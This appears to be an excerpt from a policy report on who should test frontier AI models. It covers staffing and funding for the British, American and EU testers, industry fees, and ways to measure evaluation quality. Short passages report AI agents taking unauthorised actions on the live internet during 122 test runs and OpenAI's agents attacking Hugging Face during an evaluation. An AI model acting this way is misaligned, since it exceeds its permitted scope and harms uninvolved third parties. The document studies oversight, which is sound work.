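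### Which industries governments inspect themselves

Their nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, include aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They rated each one low, medium or high on seven factors: how uncertain the risk is, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much the public cares, how concentrated the market is, how much it costs to check a company's claims, how sensitive the information is and how rare the necessary skills are.

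Each rating rests on a rough proxy. The salary of a typical specialist stands for rarity of skill, and the share of technical standards still in draft helps to measure uncertainty. For market concentration they used the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. They assumed that AI has two firms with 25 per cent of the market and four with 12.5 per cent, which gives

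2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875,

compared with 1,500 for American nuclear power. They then counted low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and took the average.

| Regime | Average score | Public body's audit staff | Staff if scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.4 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.3 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
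| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.9 | Not estimated | Hundreds |

Public bodies generally did more of the auditing in the regimes with higher scores. The score for AI ranges from below the score for power grids to above the score for nuclear plants, because Stein and colleagues were unsure how dangerous AI is and how many companies will build it. An official who thinks the danger is moderate could use the same method to justify leaving most of the auditing to private firms.

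The decision procedure they drew from these cases has three steps. An official first asks whether an evaluation is critical, meaning that the risks are severe or poorly understood, the information is sensitive, or the developer's claims are expensive to check. A critical evaluation should go to a public body or to experts it appoints, never to a firm the developer picks. The official then asks who has, or could soon build, the staff, skills and access to do the work. This question matters most when there are many evaluations to do, as with radio devices, which are too numerous for officials to test one by one. Finally, the official matches the evaluation to the kind of evaluator that has the qualities it needs most.

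Applied to AI, this gives public bodies the tests that involve both a danger to national security and access to more than the model's inputs and outputs, such as a study of whether a model with its safeguards removed could help build a biological weapon. Private firms, under public oversight, could handle routine benchmarks, governance reviews and most security audits. The split is sensible, although giving security audits to private firms seems its weakest part. A report on how to steal a frontier model's weights would interest a foreign intelligence service at least as much as a biology test would, and Stein and colleagues allow for exceptions in such cases.

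The study recorded who does the auditing but not how well they do it, so copying the pattern could repeat a mistake. Aviation, for example, comes second in the table, yet its regulator approved the 737 MAX. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effects of seven factors. The procedure is best treated as a useful list of questions.

### How many testers a large country needs

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains both dangerous and concentrated. They scaled each regulator's staff to an AI industry with $25 billion in American revenue, so 40 nuclear cybersecurity staff became more than a thousand. They call the result a rough first approximation. It is fragile because doubling the industry's revenue would double the estimate even if developers released the same number of models.

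The number of staff can also be estimated from the workload. Stein and colleagues assume that studying a single threat can take up to a dozen people. Suppose a public body examines five threats in each new model, which takes 60 people four weeks, and ten developers each release a model every six weeks. A team of 60 can test 13 models a year, so testing all 87 or so releases would take nearly seven teams, or about 400 people. Testing only every third release in full would take about 130. Both estimates support "hundreds", though they depend heavily on how long a test is assumed to take.

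Most of these people would have to be specialists. Technical staff make up more than 70 per cent of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which assesses products directly. An agency that only supervises private auditors can manage with more generalists, but it also learns less. Stein and colleagues think this is a reason for the state to do some testing now, while the methods are still unsettled. In health care and aviation, public bodies learned from direct access to companies and later handed some of the work to private auditors.

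### Three public testers and whether developers can refuse them

The British, American and European bodies differ so much that the phrase "public provision" hardly describes them all.

| | AI Security Institute (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About £66m a year, with £120m more announced in October 2026 | $10m a year | Funded through the Commission; €9m tender for outside testers |
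| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than 125 in 2025, across all its duties |
| Legal power to test | None | None | Can demand access, order changes and seek fines |
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Only at the risk of a fine, if it sells the model in the EU |

Britain's institute is the best-funded public tester of frontier models. Mint's *AI oversight* traces this to £240 million from the government in 2025. The extra £120 million came in the October Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute cannot compel anybody to do anything, so it needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the American government's tolerance. In a letter published in September, it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1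 model, The Indian Express reports. By October it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models.

The American centre has the opposite advantage, since most frontier developers are American companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government. CAISI's agreements also allow it to test models in classified settings, which few private firms could do. But developers can still decline, and the executive order of June 2026 states that its testing framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

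Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government has to listen to the centre either. The centre had apparently tested one of Anthropic's most advanced models days before the administration blocked them in June, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

Before its legal powers took effect, the European Commission could see only what AI companies chose to show it. By May 2026, it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the Mythos model without getting access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* contrasts this with OpenAI, which volunteered access to a cybersecurity model.

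Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, normally as a first step, and to evaluate a model itself if the answers are not good enough, Mondaq explains. It can also investigate a suspected large-scale risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market.

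A developer can still avoid a European evaluation by keeping the model out of Europe. A company that uses its most dangerous model only in its own offices in California is unlikely to face one. The Office also needs staff to make use of its right of access, and it has far less experience of testing than the British institute. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had evaluated a frontier model under its new powers.

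### What British testing has found

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release widely. The main test used a cyber range, a private network of computers built for practising attacks. This one imitated a company's network, and taking it over required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

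Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The test network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's would be, because no staff were watching for intruders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that Mythos could take over a small, weakly defended network on its own, but little evidence about whether it could do the same to a bank's.

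The test was still worth public money. A developer's claim that its own model is too dangerous to release may be true, but it also advertises the model, so rivals and ministers had reason to question it. An outside body with nothing to sell confirmed that the abilities were real. It also produced comparable results by testing several companies' models on the same range, which no developer could have done for its competitors.

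Some evidence suggests that the institute also finds faults that developers then fix. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with three of their 2026 models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American centre. This comparison is crude, since developers choose what to list and the American centre may report its findings in secret. But the difference is what one would expect, given that the British institute has several times as much money.

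The American centre has helped to produce at least one new test, DualChem, through a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data. Its 600 chemistry questions cover knowledge that could be used for good or harm, such as how to make a particular molecule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 frontier models averaged roughly 50 per cent and the best scored 67. More worryingly, models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous, and how often they answered did not seem to depend on whether the likely benefit exceeded the risk.

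Keeping the questions secret, as Scale has done, should keep the test useful for longer. The partnership is awkward, though, because Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025 and the government may use Scale's test on Meta's models.

### When the test itself does harm

The British institute ran another test in July 2026 that turned out to be risky in itself. Across 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The finding is valuable because an agent that exceeds its instructions during a test may well do the same when working for a customer. But anyone affected by those actions had not agreed to take part in a government experiment.

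This problem grows with the quality of the test. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one run out of a hundred. A tester who runs it ten times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour, and will probably miss it. Over 122 runs the chance is

1 − 0.99¹²² ≈ 0.71,

so the tester will probably find it. But if the agent is connected to real systems, finding it means that the harm has happened. An evaluation large enough to detect rare misconduct is also large enough to cause some.

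As a precaution, the tester can replace the agent's internet connection with a simulated internet, but a model is more likely to recognise a simulation as a test. A compromise is to let the agent reach a short list of real sites whose owners have agreed, block all other traffic, and have a person watching who can stop the run. This costs more per run, so the tester can afford fewer runs.

Developers have had the same trouble on a larger scale, most seriously when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so such incidents don't show that public testers are less careful. But a public body that tests dangerous systems should follow the rules it wants for developers, including telling the people affected, and someone outside the body should investigate when a test reaches systems it wasn't meant to. This matters more if the body's evaluations are secret, because outsiders would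 otherwise never learn of the mistake.

### Salaries that cannot match the laboratories

Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts the American centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre's budget has stayed at $10 million for three years. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. That would pay for more than 300 people, which is in the range that Stein and colleagues suggest.

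A larger budget helps a public body hire AI testers only if it is allowed to spend the money on higher salaries. Britain's institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, far more than most civil servants earn but well below what a leading developer pays a senior researcher. American bank regulators faced a similar problem, and in 1989 Congress let them set their own pay outside the normal federal scale. A similar exemption for AI testers would be an easy reform. It would not close the pay gap completely, but some people will accept less money to work in the public interest, especially if they get to see every company's models instead of one.

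Short tours bring in people with recent experience but reduce independence somewhat, because an evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI in 18 months has a reason not to annoy it. The usual remedy is a waiting period before the move, though a long one would deter the few people who have that experience. Excluding anyone who has worked for a developer would be worse, because very few people know how to test a frontier model and have never worked for a company that makes one. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as the centre's director in April before the White House removed him, reportedly because of his former employer.

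### Access by goodwill and a mandate that changes with the government

The British institute, like any evaluator that relies on a developer's invitation, risks not being invited back if it publishes a harsh report. There is no evidence that this risk has softened its findings, and its Mythos results reflected poorly on the model's safety. But outsiders cannot see which tests the institute chose not to request.

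A government can secure access to models directly by giving its evaluators a legal right to it. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate each model and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

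That last rule protects companies from an agency that never answers, which they have reason to fear. It also means an underfunded agency would let models through by default, especially when several developers released models in the same month. A fairer rule might let the agency ask a judge for more time if it had already found something alarming.

Political instability has probably damaged the American centre more than refusals have. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and took its present name in 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Fall, who succeeded Burns as director, stayed for three months. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the president's new order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security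 Concerns Grow* describes this partly as a struggle over who would control model testing. The Associated Press reports that staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more money and prominence, while others fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings.

Being close to the president helps a testing body when the president wants its findings, but puts it at risk when they are inconvenient. A law could guard against this by giving the director a fixed term and the centre a right to publish, with exceptions for secrets that would help attackers. H.R. 9363 would at least establish the centre in law, making it harder to abolish quietly. Britain's institute has been more stable, but it is a directorate of a government department with no statute of its own, so a future minister could redirect it almost as easily.

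### A tester that also promotes the industry

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in 2025, he said that it would "evaluate and enhance US innovation", as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. These two jobs can conflict, because a tester who correctly finds that the leading American model is unsafe has evaluated it well but set back US innovation.

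Britain and the EU have milder versions of the same conflict. The British institute belongs to the department responsible for using AI to grow the economy, and the EU's AI Office both supports and polices European AI companies. In October the British government accepted up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity programme, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The programme is separate from the institute, but a government that relies on a developer's gift for its biological defences may hesitate to publish an embarrassing report about that developer.

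The United States has twice separated promoting an industry from regulating it, both times rather late. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to promote air travel until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a crash in Florida killed 110 people. The agency's handling of the 737 MAX later showed that this change had not ended its habit of promoting the industry, so a separate agency is probably the stronger remedy.

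One argument for keeping the two together is that developers share more with a body they regard as helpful, and a tester that relies on voluntary access needs them to share. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which it might not do for a strict regulator. The argument is much weaker once the tester has a legal right of access.

### A test that people mistake for approval

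A hospital that learns the government tested a model before release may assume the government considers the model safe. The British institute has said it does not aim to designate any AI system as safe, but few customers will read the disclaimer.

Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous fault, and a government test finds such a fault 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, ten are faulty and the test catches six. Four of the 94 that pass are still faulty, so the risk is a little over 4 per cent for a model that passes, compared with 10 per cent for an untested one. This is a useful improvement, but customers could end up less safe than before if they take a pass as a guarantee and stop making checks of their own that would have caught most of the faults.

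Compulsory review would make the confusion worse, because a model released after the NSA's 30 days would look approved even if the agency had run out of time. The tester can reduce the problem by publishing, for each model, the exact version it examined, how long it had, which dangers it looked for and which it ignored. A ban on using the tester's name in advertising would also help. The American centre can do neither because it may not publish, which is another drawback of that restriction.

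### Making developers pay for public testers

The FDA charges a company more than $4 million to review an application for a new drug that includes clinical data. Fees from industry supply nearly half of the agency's budget and a larger share of its spending on drug regulation. Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992, when reviews were slow and the agency could not afford enough staff. In return, the agency accepted targets for review times. According to the Government Accountability Office, the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

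Stein and colleagues recommend a similar mixture of public money and industry fees for AI. This mixture would avoid much of λ and make the companies that create the risk pay for examining it. Ten developers contributing an average of $10 million each would raise the $100 million that Obernolte thinks the American centre needs. However, an agency that depends on an industry's money may start to serve the industry.

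In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the two months before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those drugs had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the agency's most serious warning. The estimates are very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and the confidence interval for the withdrawal estimate runs from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data.

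Other research is more reassuring. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) compared drugs approved before and after the fees began and found no significant difference in the share that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, which weakens this result too, because the study could easily have missed a moderate increase. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper limit for the years of life lost to drugs that were later withdrawn was about 56,000.

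Both sets of findings can be true, since faster reviews may have done more good than harm overall while deadlines led to some careless decisions. None of the studies isolates the effect of the money, because the FDA received the fees, the extra staff and the deadlines together. The evidence against the deadlines is stronger than the evidence against the fees. The fee is due whether or not the agency approves the drug, so reviewers have no personal reason to favour a company because it paid, but they have a reason to finish on time.

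The bargaining over the targets may be a more serious route for industry influence. The law that authorises the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. The agency is in a weak position to resist because it would lose a large part of its staff if the talks failed. Congress has limited this somewhat by allowing the agency to collect the fees only if its taxpayer funding stays above a minimum.

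A public AI tester could collect fees from developers without accepting most of the terms attached to them. A compulsory levy, like the one that could finance a pooled evaluation fund, would pay for the tester regardless of its findings. A levy is better than a fee per model, which would encourage developers to describe a new model as a small update to an old one.

Deadlines are harder to avoid, because a delay of several months can cost an AI developer far more than the levy. But the American AI Security Act would impose a harsher deadline than the drug law. When the FDA misses its target, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Under the bill, the model could be released if the review was late, so reviewers would have to rush their judgement or risk the model being released without one.

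## Combining the instruments and checking that they work

A government can sensibly use different instruments for different parts of AI safety evaluation, because some tasks are secret, some are routine, and some still lack a good method.

| Task | Instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governance audits | Mandate, with a public body assigning a private auditor | Accountants and lawyers can already check whether a company followed its procedures, but a developer that picks its auditor can pick a lenient one |
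| Security audits | Mandate, using private firms with security clearance; public staff check the protection of model weights | Many firms can test a network, but a report on how to steal a model would be valuable to a spy |
| Routine model tests | Mandate on the developer to run set tests, with back-checks on a sample | The tests are cheap and automated, so a second evaluator can repeat them exactly |
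| Sensitive model tests | Public provision, with a legal right of access | The findings could help attackers, and no contract can list every danger worth pursuing |
| Incident investigation | Public provision, with power to demand records | The company under investigation should not choose the questions or the evidence |
| New test methods | Grants and prizes | Rivals can copy a good method free, so nobody has enough reason to pay for one |

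This is close to the division of labour that Stein and colleagues recommend, except that a public body assigns the auditors and keeps the most sensitive security work. Their staffing estimates from early 2024 vary widely by task. An automated benchmark takes one to three people for a week, and the tests in a security audit take two to five people for a month. Searching a model for dangerous abilities could take 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks prove high.

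The tasks also depend on one another. Before a release, the developer's staff run the routine tests while public testers look for the most dangerous abilities. If the public testers find a fault, the developer fixes it and the testers test again. The governance auditor later checks that managers waited for the second test before the release. If something still goes wrong, investigators work out which step failed.

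### What a small programme would cost

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and a public body assigns three evaluators to each release for six weeks. The work comes to

5 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 360 person-weeks a year,

or about 8 full-time staff at 44 working weeks each. A standing team of four at each developer adds 20 people, for a total of about 28. At $400,000 a head, including overheads, they cost about $11.3 million a year. If taxes pay for them and λ is 0.30, the cost to society is about $14.7 million.

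Most of the money goes to the standing teams, so they need a good justification. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this argument. But the agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and outsiders who arrive shortly before a release would normally see none of those.

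| Scenario | Staff | Staff cost | Cost to society if taxes pay | Levy per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 28 | $11.3m | $14.7m | $2.3m |
| Releases triple | 45 | $17.8m | $23.2m | $3.6m |
| Six people in each standing team | 38 | $15.3m | $19.9m | $3.1m |
| Ten people for four weeks on each release | 38 | $15.3m | $19.9m | $3.1m |
| 100 people for four weeks on each release | 202 | $80.7m | $104.9m | $16.1m |

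If releases triple, the cost rises by only 58 per cent, because the standing teams stay the same size. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an example of work that does not grow with the number of releases. METR assessed each company as a whole, using the company's most capable internal models and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whatever the companies release.

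Time would be a harder problem than money. A developer that released a model every month would need a new six-week evaluation to start before the last one had finished. Releases may also bunch up. If all five developers released a model in the same six weeks, the public body would need 15 evaluators but have only eight. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts and agreeing contracts in advance, so the body can call on them quickly.

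In the base case, a levy would save most of the $3.4 million that λ adds. Each developer would pay about $2.3 million. For the smallest company that Illinois requires to have an audit, that is less than 0.5 per cent of revenue.

The American centre's $10 million a year would not quite cover the base case, while the British institute's £66 million would cover it about seven times over. But those budgets also have to pay for computing and research, which the example leaves out, and the example assumes fairly light testing. At the top of Stein and colleagues' range, with 100 people on each release, staff costs alone would use roughly the whole British budget.

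The largest cost might be delayed releases, which don't appear in any budget. If each evaluation has a one in ten chance of causing a delay that costs the developer $50 million, as in the earlier example, 20 releases bring an expected loss of $100 million a year. Society would lose less, because customers can buy from a rival in the meantime. Even counting the full $100 million, the programme would be worth having if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by about 1.2 percentage points, but nobody can currently measure whether it would.

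### A country with frontier developers and a country without them

Because most frontier developers are based in the United States, its government can send evaluators into their offices, require standing teams, examine models that a company uses only internally, and demand records after an incident. It can therefore carry out every task in the table, and the $11.3 million programme is designed for a country in this position.

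Such a country can also set the terms on which evaluators work. According to Reuters, METR proposed in October that developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A legislature can require these terms, which evaluators would otherwise have to negotiate.

A country that only imports frontier models cannot place staff inside a developer without the developer's consent. It could test each release, which would take the 8 staff from the example and cost about $3.3 million a year. But if ten importing countries did this separately, they would spend $33 million a year between them, and developers would face ten sets of similar tests. A shared tester could do the work for about $330,000 a year per country. Developers would also find it harder to refuse a body that represents ten markets.

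The EU has come closest to this kind of sharing. TNW (2026) reports that no country may have more than three members on the EU's scientific panel, and that at least 80 per cent of members must come from the EU and closely associated European countries. A warning from the panel can lead to a Commission investigation, which puts more pressure on an American developer than a small member state could on its own. To share in the same way, countries outside the EU would need a treaty or something similar.

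Conditions on purchases are quicker to arrange. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want government contracts to require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. A health ministry could ask for an evaluation of the exact version it will use and for prompt notice of any serious incident. A small country is a minor customer, so it will probably do best to copy conditions that a larger buyer has already obtained.

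A country that imports AI models should do some testing of its own, even if it shares a tester with other countries. A model's safeguards may work less well in the country's language, or the model may give dangerous advice about local medicines. Testing for these problems requires only black-box access and a few people, and a foreign institute is unlikely to do it.

The United States should therefore put most of its money into public testers and standing teams, backed by a legal duty on developers to admit them. The importing country should pay its share of a joint tester, hire a few people for local tests, and use its purchasing rules to get information from developers.

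### Whether to build supply first or set a date first

Illinois began by passing a law that requires audits, but delayed the requirement until 2028. California's SB 813 instead creates designated auditors first, without requiring anyone to hire them. An AI governance specialist told CIO Dive that this was "the first step" towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's earlier law, SB 53, on similar grounds. Companies disclose how they manage risk, officials check their claims, and legislators use the evidence to write later laws. The report acknowledges that this is a compromise, because acting too early could lock in bad rules while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks.

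The better order depends largely on whether a deadline attracts people to the work. Suppose a country needs 60 evaluators and has 20. If it trains 15 a year and a tenth of its evaluators leave the field each year, it will reach 60 in the fourth year. If a deadline in law raises the number of recruits to 25 a year, it will reach 60 in the second year. But if the deadline attracts no extra recruits, the country will have only 45 evaluators when a duty begins after two years. A quarter of the work will go undone or go to people who can't do it properly.

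Voluntary demand is already bringing in some new evaluators. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that good evaluators are still scarce. A duty might therefore at first be more useful for improving evaluators' access than for increasing the number of evaluations.

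A government could reasonably introduce some duties before it builds up evaluation capacity and others afterwards. Incident reports and a right of access for public testers need few new evaluators, so those duties can begin almost immediately. The government can set a fixed date for mandatory governance audits, since accounting and law firms can adapt in a year or two. For sensitive model tests, it is safer to hire and train the public team before requiring every release to wait for its testing.

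A law could also make a duty begin once enough evaluators are qualified, or on a set date if that comes first. Without the set date, developers could postpone the duty indefinitely by giving new evaluators too little work to learn from.

### When to change instruments

The first choice of instrument will probably be wrong for some tasks. Several signs would justify a change:

- Developers that can afford evaluation stop buying it, or restrict what evaluators may see. More money will not help, so a mandate should replace the subsidy or pledge.
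- Audit reports arrive late and fees rise, but the number of auditors does not. The government should pay for training and postpone whatever nobody is able to do.
- Back-checks keep finding serious faults at companies that private auditors have passed. If removing the worst auditors does not solve the problem, public staff should take over the task.
- Independent teams that test the same model consistently get the same result. The test has become routine, so private firms can run it while public testers move on to newer dangers.
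- Public testers rarely find anything that developers had not already found. The government should change what they examine or end that part of the programme.

It would be best to set thresholds for these signs before the programme starts, because an agency is unlikely to give up work voluntarily. A threshold might be two consecutive years in which at least a fifth of reports are late.

### Measuring whether evaluation works

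Counting completed audits measures how much evaluators do, but not how well they find flaws. Deliberately planting flaws in models can test this, and so help distinguish an evaluator who found nothing because a model was safe from one who searched badly. Anthropic's researchers did this when they trained a model to have a hidden goal. A public body could run such tests regularly. It could also briefly switch off a safeguard at a developer, with the managers' agreement, to see whether the standing team noticed. The tests should include some models without planted flaws, because otherwise an evaluator who called every model dangerous would pass.

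If evaluators find 14 of 20 planted flaws in a year, their detection rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 88 per cent. Finding 16 the next year would therefore not be good evidence of improvement.

Agreement on back-checks needs a correction for luck. Suppose two evaluators check the same 100 claims by a developer, such as whether it ran a particular test. Each marks ten claims as false, and they agree on 84 of the 100. That sounds good, but two people who each picked ten claims at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

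κ = (p − e)/(1 − e),

where p is the share on which they agree and e is the share expected by chance. Here κ is (0.84 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The evaluators in fact agreed on only two of the false claims.

When measuring the time from finding a fault to repairing it, the repair should count as complete only once the evaluator has tested again and confirmed it. Otherwise a developer could train the model to pass one particular test and leave the underlying fault. The measure must also include faults that remain open. If a developer takes a week to fix each of three faults and leaves seven others open for a year, the average for completed repairs alone is one week, which is a very misleading summary of its record.

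After each serious incident, investigators should ask whether anyone had evaluated the system involved. If nobody had, the regime needs a wider scope. If evaluators examined it and missed the fault, they need better tests or more access. If they found the fault and the developer ignored it, the problem is enforcement. If Apollo's argument is right, the Hugging Face attack involved a system that no outsider had evaluated. The total number of incidents is a poor measure by itself, since it may rise just because more people use AI or companies report more honestly.

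None of these figures shows what would have happened without the regime. A government could learn more by choosing ten of the year's 20 releases at random and assigning each an additional evaluation team with white-box access. If these teams find serious faults in five of the releases that the ordinary evaluation missed, the ordinary evaluation is clearly inadequate. If they find none, that is weaker evidence that the ordinary evaluation is adequate, since both may have missed the same faults.

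Someone outside the programme should collect and publish the results. Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits are. Insurers are promising funders because they lose money if they rely on a bad audit.

### A simulated market for AI evaluation

A trial with real developers would take at least a year, so a government might want to simulate its rules first. The simulation by Dave and colleagues, published in October 2026, includes a regulator, though it was not built for choosing between mandates, subsidies and public provision. In some runs, fixed rules determined every decision. In others, language models played the developers, regulator and funders, while customers still followed fixed rules.

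The main experiment compared a market in which all 13 tests were public with one in which all were private. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs were closest to what the test measured. They ran the fixed-rule version 50 times under each condition and the language-model version 10 times. With language models, private tests narrowed the gap on ten tests and widened it in every run on the other three: following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With fixed rules, private tests narrowed the gap on nine.

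The clinical test shows why secrecy could backfire. It mostly measures medical knowledge, but in the simulation the private questions gave more credit for general reasoning, in which developers had invested more. Scores rose even though the models were no more useful to hospitals. The consistent pattern disappeared when the private questions had the same weighting as the public ones, so the result depends on an assumed difference in what the questions measure. A public tester should therefore check that its secret questions match its published description of what the test measures.

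The simulation shows much less about regulation. Every reported run used one regulator with one set of thresholds in a single jurisdiction, and the regulator's audits could not stop a release. Dave and colleagues also chose the effects of an audit in advance, including a 15 per cent cut in the efficiency of the developer's research for three months, so the simulation cannot show whether audits work. They describe an experiment on whether audits make developers keep voluntary safety promises, which would be relevant to the White House Accord, but they have not run it.

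They ran a small experiment on evaluators who take money from developers. Developers could pay to submit several versions of a model, publish only the best score, and get early information about new tests. Across 30 fixed-rule runs, the Herfindahl index of market concentration rose by about 410 points, although this could easily have been chance. In two runs with language models, it fell by about 290. In both of those runs, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction widened slightly, and safety's share of developers' spending fell by about one percentage point on average. Two runs are far too few to guide policy, and the Gujarat experiment is much better evidence on who should pay evaluators.

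A government could still use the simulation to look for possible side effects before a pilot. The code already includes a stricter and a more permissive regulator, and comparing them might suggest side effects such as developers cutting other safety work during an audit.
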